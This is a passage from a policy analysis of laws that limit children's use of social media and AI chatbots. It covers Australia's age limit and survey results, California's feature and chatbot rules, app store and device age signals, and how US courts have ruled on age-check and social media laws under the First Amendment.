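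The duty extends beyond pornography. Social networks and search engines that children are likely to use must assess the risks to children and take proportionate measures, which can include age checks. They must prevent children from encountering the most harmful material, known in the law as "primary priority content". For the next category, "priority content", they must provide access suited to the child's age.

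Visits to a website are a poor measure of whether a law requiring age checks protects children. If a site's British traffic falls after it starts checking ages, the missing visitors may be children, adults who refused to show a document, or people of any age who now use a site that ignores the law or who appear to be in another country. The same problem arises in American states that make pornographic sites check ages. A better test would be to ask children what they still encounter and compare their answers with those of similar children in a place without the law.

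In June 2026, the British government announced plans to stop social media platforms from offering their services to under-16s. Barnes and colleagues describe the plan as broadly similar to Australia's, with additional restrictions. If the final law covers services instead of accounts, platforms would also have to deal with children who use them without logging in, as ten of the 13 Australian children in the regulator's survey did.

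Germany already has rules for pornography sites, and a recent reform also requires operating system providers and app stores to integrate parental controls.

### California's rule on features

California's AB 1709 targets features that keep under-16s on social media, such as autoplay and infinite scroll. LAist's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) describes it as a ban on teenagers using "addictive" platforms. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2026 as part of a package that also limits how long children can chat with chatbots. LAist's *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026) counts 13 laws in the package.

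A rule that restricts features can ban the endless feed while letting a 14-year-old stay in touch with friends. That removes the main reason Australian teenagers gave for not complying with the age limit, and it gives teenagers less reason to lie about their age.

The rule still requires a platform to know who is under 16, so false birthdates remain a problem. A platform could avoid this by dropping the features for everyone, but few companies will want to, because autoplay for adults makes them money.

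AB 1709 is too new for anyone to have measured its effects, so the evidence does not yet show that feature rules work better than account limits. Like the design rules for chatbots, it is also harder to check than a ban, because an inspector has to study a product closely to tell whether a company has replaced infinite scroll with something equally hard to stop using.

### Chatbots need no friends on the same service

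A teenager who quits Instagram while their friends stay loses contact with them, but one who quits a companion app can open another the same evening without losing touch with anyone. This could make a limit on chatbots easier to accept, because no peer group pulls the child back, but it also makes the limit easier to evade, because the next app works just as well without friends on it. The three-quarters threshold is therefore weak evidence of whether teenagers would comply with a companion chatbot ban such as the GUARD Act.

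Companion apps are hard to leave because a child who switches loses a chatbot that remembers months of conversation and has to start the relationship again. SB 1119 will switch memory off by default, which makes leaving easier.

The Australian survey found no significant change in how often children used AI chatbots, assistants or companions. This is mildly reassuring for those who fear that social media limits will push children towards chatbots, but most of the children still had social media, so few needed a replacement for it.

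### Schoolwork, embedded chatbots and use without an account

About 68 percent of Australian parents supported the social media limit both before and after it began. Support for keeping under-16s off ChatGPT might be lower, because children use it for schoolwork, and even parents who want TikTok gone may set up an account for homework help. Limits on general assistants therefore have to apply to particular functions, which only the deployer can change.

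Chatbots also appear inside other products. A child who loses a Snapchat account loses its My AI chatbot too, but Australia's law would not cover a chatbot inside a messaging app or a game, because it exempts those services. A list of ten platforms was manageable for social media, but a regulator would struggle to list every companion app and every search engine, browser or toy that contains an assistant.

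The contrast between YouTube and Snapchat is the finding that applies best to AI products. A companion app that requires a login resembles Snapchat, so closing a child's account would probably reduce use, at least of that app. An assistant that anyone can use on its website without logging in resembles YouTube, and a child who loses an account can keep using it.

Using a service without an account is a different experience, though. One Australian child between 10 and 12 wrote that viewing social media as a guest was "limited". A chatbot that cannot recognise returning visitors cannot draw on months of past conversations, which should make it harder for a lonely child to grow attached to it. It can still give dangerous advice about self-harm on a first visit, and the company has no account history to help it guess the user's age and no linked parent to alert. Protection in those conversations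 has to come from how the model behaves with everyone, or from rules that treat visitors without accounts as minors.

### Which findings bear on placement

Half of the Australian children who kept an account said the platform had never asked them to confirm their age. The Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center's *Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In* treats this as a finding about platforms rather than children. The Age Verification Providers Association's *BMJ publishes research confirming age assurance is not being deployed in Australia* argues that platforms have barely used age checks, so nobody has properly tested the law. The association's members sell age checks, but the surveys support its argument.

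Biometric Update's *Survey shows social media firms ignoring Australia's minimum age law* quotes one platform that argued instead that age verification works best at the app store. The reasons children gave for still having accounts allow a partial test of that claim and the case for an age signal from the phone. Children could give more than one reason.

| Why the child still had an account | Share | Would an age from the phone or store have helped? |
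|---|---|---|
| The platform had not asked for confirmation of age | 50.2% | Only if the platform had to act on it |
| The account listed an age of 16 or over | 37.1% | Yes, if the phone held the true age |
| The platform's check got the age wrong | 18.2% | Yes, if the phone held the true age |
| A parent helped | 10.9% | No, since the parent could also enter a false age on the phone |
| The child opened a new account after losing one | 8.5% | Often, since the phone would report the same age again |

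The first reason shows only that enforcement is hard. A platform that ignores the age question can also ignore an age signal, although California's law would stop it from claiming that it did not know a user's age. A Texas-style store check would also have missed many of these accounts, because it applies only to new store accounts and most of the children had their social media accounts before the law began.

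The second and third reasons do favour a signal. If a parent entered the correct birth date when setting up a child's phone, it could contradict both a false age on an account and a mistaken face estimate. It is unknown how many parents would enter the date correctly, and Australia's figures cannot show this because they come from a system with no such signal.

Enforcement also matters to where safeguards should sit. After a year, the Australian regulator was still investigating five very large platforms, all with lawyers, money and a presence in the country. A regulator that relied only on duties for deployers would have to repeat that work for every small companion app. This strengthens the argument for having stores keep out apps that are entirely adult, but it doesn't show that a store could supervise a general assistant.

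The survey of parents weakens one argument for leaving control at home. Among children who had used social media, the share whose parents did not know rose by ten percentage points, mostly among parents of girls and of children aged 10 to 12. Some children may have hidden their use, and some parents may have assumed that the law had stopped it. The regulator also suggests that publicity before the law may have made parents unusually attentive during the first survey. If a ban on companion chatbots had the same effect, parents would be less likely to notice a child who got around it.

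### Comparing states as their laws begin

Several Australian results are still to come. The regulator will continue surveying children up to November and December 2027 and will add phone tracking data, which do not depend on what children are willing to admit. Barnes and colleagues planned a 12-month follow-up for December 2026. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-wave study of mental health. If the courts force platforms to check ages properly, these studies will measure a limit that most under-16s actually encounter.

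Studies of Australia's social media law cannot compare an app store rule with a device signal, because the law imposes neither. American states can provide that comparison. Texas has had an app store rule since June 2026, and California's device signal starts on January 1, 2027. Alabama's app store law starts the same day as California's, so in one respect it is a better match for California than Texas's is, because researchers can still survey families in both states before either law takes effect.

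The researchers should choose children who are about to get a first phone, because both store laws start with new accounts. They would also need a similar group in a state with neither law. If companion chatbot use fell by eight points in California and by three in the comparison state, they could attribute about five points of the drop to the signal.

Such effects may be small, so the samples must be large. A simple comparison would need about 1,100 children in each state to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference the size of Australia's fall in use, from 85.9 to 81.5 percent. For each child, researchers should record the true age, the age each chatbot company had on file, whether the child used a browser instead of an app, what the parents knew, and how the child was sleeping and feeling.

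California's schedule will provide a second test. From January to June 2027, chatbot companies there will receive age signals but will not yet have to apply SB 1119's time limits and other defaults. If companies have more accurate ages during those months but children's chatbot use changes only after July 1, the deployer's duties will have caused the change.

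## What United States courts have allowed

Researchers can compare California with Alabama only if both states' laws stay in force, and American judges have blocked several child-safety laws before they took effect. Challengers usually rely on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict what people say, write or read. The amendment protects minors too, though courts let states restrict minors' access to some material that adults may see.

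### Three levels of scrutiny

A case often turns on how demanding a test the judge applies:

- Strict scrutiny applies mainly to laws that treat speech differently because of its content. The government must have a compelling reason, and no less restrictive measure may work as well. Few laws pass.
- Intermediate scrutiny applies to content-neutral laws that affect speech incidentally. The law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.
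- Rational-basis review applies when a law does not restrict protected speech. A reasonable link to a legitimate aim is enough.

How much parental controls count in court depends on the level of scrutiny. Under strict scrutiny, a court can strike down a law because parental controls are available, but under intermediate scrutiny, a less restrictive alternative is not enough by itself to defeat a law.

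### Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton

In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* that requires age checks on commercial websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. The appeals court had applied rational-basis review, and the challengers wanted strict scrutiny. By six votes to three, the justices applied intermediate scrutiny and found that the law met that standard.

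Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that requiring adults to prove their age on sexually explicit sites was constitutional because shielding children from such content is important, according to NHPR's *Supreme Court allows Mississippi social media law to go into effect* (2025). Minors have no right to see this material, and the majority considered the burden on adults incidental.

An erotic chatbot resembles these websites, so a law requiring it to check ages has a good chance of being upheld. The ruling applies less clearly to a companion chatbot that is affectionate but never sexual. The GUARD Act would ban minors from both. To defend the ban on non-sexual companions, the government would need an argument that does not depend on pornography.

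The companies' best precedent is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. AEI's *Restricting Minors' Access to Social Media* identifies the reach of these two decisions as a main point of disagreement among judges.

### The Texas app store law

Texas's SB 2420 applies to every app, whatever its content. CCIA and Students Engaged in Advancing Texas, an advocacy group, challenged it in separate lawsuits in October 2025. On December 23, nine days before the law was due to take effect, District Judge Robert Pitman issued an injunction that stopped the state from enforcing it. He compared the law to requiring every bookstore to check each customer's age at the door and get a parent's consent before a minor could enter or buy a book.

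Pitman applied strict scrutiny, partly because the law exempts some emergency services and standardised-test providers from parental consent. He also found some of the law's terms too vague. In May 2026, he refused to suspend the injunction while Texas appealed (*Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton*, 2026).

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, suspended it later that month without giving reasons. Eric Goldman, a law professor who opposes all online age-check mandates, objects in *Fifth Circuit Keeps Doing Fifth Circuit Things* that an unexplained order is almost impossible to appeal.

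The court replaced that order on June 4 with a reasoned one, the Fifth Circuit's *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026). The panel thought Pitman had probably made several mistakes:

- An app listing proposes a commercial transaction, even for a free app, because users pay with their data. Intermediate scrutiny is therefore the most that applies, and the law probably passes it.
- The exemptions do not make the whole law depend on content, and a court could strike them out and leave the rest.
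- The law's terms are clear enough.
- An injunction could protect only the plaintiffs and identified CCIA members, not every company in Texas.

Judge Haynes agreed only with the result, so these are the reasons of two of the three judges.

The commercial argument fits app stores better than chatbots. Downloading an app involves accepting terms and often paying, but a teenager's conversation with a chatbot about a breakup is not an offer to sell anything. Even if Texas wins on this argument, a state defending rules about chatbot conversations will need a different one.

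On July 6 the Supreme Court declined, without comment, to block SB 2420, according to Cobler and Nguyen. These 2026 orders let Texas enforce the law during the lawsuit, but none of them decides whether it is constitutional. In the June order, the court concluded that the state will probably win.

The Supreme Court's refusal to block a law is weak evidence that the law is constitutional. In August 2025 the Court let Mississippi enforce a law requiring age checks and parental consent on social media, and no justice dissented. Yet Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Allows Social Media Age Check Law for Now* (2025).

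The Fifth Circuit heard arguments on the Texas injunction on August 4, 2026. Sellers reports that the state's lawyer compared an app store to a shopping mall, not a bookstore, and said the law regulates contracts between minors and technology companies. The panel has not yet ruled. According to CCIA (2026), its ruling will determine whether Texas can keep enforcing the law while the full case proceeds, which will take months or years.

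### Age limits on social media

NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta, Google and X, had won injunctions against social media laws in Georgia, Louisiana and Utah. Since late 2025 the appeals courts have been more favourable to the states.

| Law | Main requirement | Latest ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Florida HB 3 | No accounts under 14; parental consent at 14 and 15 | Appeals court overturned the injunction, October 2026 |
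| Georgia SB 351 | Age checks for all users; parental consent under 16 | Appeals court rejected the challenge, October 2026 |
| Ohio's parental consent law | Parental consent under 16 | Appeals court ruled for the state, June 2026 |
| Tennessee's parental consent law | Parental consent under 18 | Appeals court revived NetChoice's attempt to block it, August 2026 |
| Texas HB 18 | Age checks; filtering of harmful content for minors | Appeals panel blocked the filtering duty, July 2026; the full court will rehear the case |

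The Florida ruling is the most useful to states because the judges considered the law's merits. HB 3 covers platforms that children use heavily and that combine algorithms with features such as infinite scroll. In November 2025 a divided panel of the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, let Florida enforce it during the appeal. According to PYMNTS, the majority considered the law "likely content neutral", partly because it applied to any platform with the listed features rather than singling out companies.

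Another Eleventh Circuit ruling went further on October 14, 2026. White (2026), in *Florida wins key ruling allowing it to enforce a law*, reports that the three judges unanimously found that HB 3 would probably survive a full challenge. They reasoned that the law does not burden substantially more speech than necessary to protect minors from social media addiction. The case now returns to the trial court.

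Georgia won the next day for a different reason. NetChoice had brought a facial challenge, which asks a court to strike down a law in all its uses. Under the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Moody v. NetChoice*, such a challenger must show that the law's unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. NetChoice named nine covered companies or services among its members, but gave neither a full list nor a proper account of other sites, according to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026). The court therefore did not decide whether the age checks violate free speech.

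That requirement would make a broad challenge to SB 1119 difficult. A trade group would have to show how California's chatbot rules affect many kinds of companion chatbots, from erotic roleplay apps to cartoon tutors. A single company could more easily prepare a challenge to the rules as they apply to its own product, but a win might help only that company.

Mike Masnick, a critic of these laws, writes in *Netchoice stories* (Masnick and Gellis) that the Ohio ruling relied on selective accounts of harm and ignored evidence that complicates those accounts. This dispute matters because even intermediate scrutiny requires the state to show a real problem. The ruling also weakens Thayer's argument for writing app store laws broadly, because that argument rested on Ohio's earlier defeat.

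Tennessee's case shows that the states' victories may not be final. MediaPost's *Tech Group Can Seek To Block Tennessee Social Media Law, Court Says* (2026) reports that NetChoice can try again to block the state's consent rule.

### Whether a chatbot's replies are speech

The Florida, Georgia and Ohio laws concern services where people communicate with each other. Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's replies, which a model generates.

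Judge Anne Conway considered whether a chatbot's output is speech in Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death. Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words, as they would from a book or video game. In May 2025 Conway allowed the company to rely on its users' rights but declined, at that stage, to treat the output as speech. In her view, the company had compared chatbots with protected media without explaining why words strung together by a language model are expression.

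That ruling came from one trial judge on a motion to dismiss and does not bind other courts. The January 2026 settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review the ruling. The later social media and app store rulings do not resolve the question either, because none of them concerned a chatbot law.

If a chatbot's replies are not speech, a state could regulate them much as it regulates other product features. If they are speech, SB 1119's limits on flattery and expressions of romantic interest look like content rules, and a court might apply strict scrutiny. A ban on children's access would raise a speech problem either way, because children also write to the chatbot and use it to find information.

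A company that claims its chatbot's replies as its own expression may be easier to hold liable for them. OpenAI could cite its *Model Spec* to show that it chooses how its models respond, but a grieving family could cite the same document to argue that the company is responsible for the replies.

Section 230, a federal law that generally stops states from holding online services liable for what other people post, may also protect chatbot companies less than social media companies. In July 2026 a Fifth Circuit panel held that Section 230 overrides Texas HB 18's duty to monitor and filter content for minors, but a chatbot operator would struggle to argue that its model's replies are other people's posts. The Eleventh Circuit held that Section 230 does not block Georgia's limits on targeted advertising, because they regulate what platforms themselves do. The same reasoning should help states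 defend rules on notifications and the use of children's chat data.

### The objection to each placement

Some of the answers below come from the states' court filings. Others are arguments a government would probably make, because some placements have not yet been tested in court.

| Placement | Strongest speech objection | The state's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Rules on what a model may write decide what adults can read in every product | Child sexual abuse images have no protection, and other output may not be speech |
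| Deployer, design rules | So-called addictive features are editorial choices | The rules govern how a product works, not what anyone says |
| Deployer, ban on minors | Minors lose lawful speech, and adults must prove their age | The harm is serious and the ban covers only products with risky features |
| App store | Everyone must prove their age to reach lawful apps, and app owners must publish ratings | The law regulates sales and minors' contracts |
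| Operating system | Companies must collect ages and pass them on, which may lead apps to restrict lawful content | Nobody has to prove an age, and the signal blocks nothing |
| Parent, where the law requires consent | A teenager cannot read or write without a parent's permission | The law supports parents' right to direct their child's upbringing |

TechFreedom (2025), a think tank that opposes Florida's law, HB 3, argues in its court brief that algorithmic recommendations and endless scrolling are "basic editorial judgments" and that rules on them should face strict scrutiny. Florida (2025) replied that HB 3 "regulates addictive design features, not children's speech". The October ruling favours Florida, although it binds only courts in three states.

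CCIA (2026) argues that the age checks and consent rules in app store laws restrict access to lawful information, and that the required age ratings compel speech. The Georgia Attorney General's Office answered a similar objection to the state's social media law by arguing that the state was regulating minors' contracts with corporations. That argument is stronger when a child accepts terms or makes a purchase than when the child only wants to read something.

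If courts decide that AI output is speech, duties on model developers would be the most vulnerable to constitutional challenge, because they would restrict adults as well as children. A ban on generating sexual images of real children would survive, but a rule against romantic dialogue for every user might not, which is another reason to tie such rules to age.

Parental controls that a company offers voluntarily raise no First Amendment problem, because the amendment restrains only governments. The CHATBOT Act's consent rule for teenagers would be open to challenge.

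### Why design rules and declared ages may fare better

A court is more likely to treat a rule as content-neutral if it turns off notifications at night than if it governs what a chatbot may say. The notification rule applies whatever the notification is about, and it leaves a teenager free to ask a chatbot about anything during the day. SB 1119 contains both types of rule, so a judge could uphold its notification and memory defaults while blocking its limits on flattery.

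Time limits fall between the two. They apply regardless of content, but after two hours they stop a child from reading or writing anything more on that chatbot. California can argue that a parent may change the limit and that the child can use other sources of information.

Some design rules also require companies to speak. SB 243 requires a chatbot to disclose that it is AI, which should be easy to defend because it is a plain fact. New York's SB S4505 requires websites to display warnings written by the state. NetChoice sued over it on November 13, 2026, arguing that New York is forcing websites to speak for the state (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). A defeat for New York would threaten mandatory warnings about a chatbot's dangers more than it would threaten AI disclosures.

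The main complaint in the Texas case does not apply to California's age signal, because the signal requires no document and blocks no app. A challenger would probably have to argue that the state is compelling companies to exchange information, or that the signal leads them to restrict minors' lawful speech. If SB 1119 imposes the restriction, a court could strike down that law and leave the signal in place.

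However, the Florida ruling narrows the advantage of design rules over bans. HB 3 denies accounts to children under 14, but the court considered it content-neutral because it applies only to platforms with certain features. Supporters of the GUARD Act could argue that persistent affection and a simulated relationship are also features. Companies would reply that a chatbot's affection consists of words, and that a law that applies because of those words depends on content.

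### The decisions to watch

The Fifth Circuit's ruling on SB 2420 will matter most for app stores. If the judges confirm that downloads are commercial transactions, Louisiana's law will be much safer, because Louisiana is also in the Fifth Circuit. Courts reviewing the laws in Utah, Alabama and California would not have to follow the ruling.

The full Fifth Circuit will also reconsider Texas HB 18, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Will Review Texas Content-Filtering Law Ruling*. Its decision could show how far a state can make a deployer filter content for minors. After its October defeat in Florida, NetChoice was considering its options, which could include asking the Supreme Court to hear the case. A Supreme Court decision would clarify whether states can require age checks for services that are not pornographic.

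None of these cases is likely to decide whether a chatbot's replies are speech. The lawsuits that families and eight states have brought against OpenAI could raise the question, as could a challenge to SB 1119 before its main duties take effect in July 2027. Legislators cannot know how far they may control what a chatbot says to a child until an appeals court answers it.
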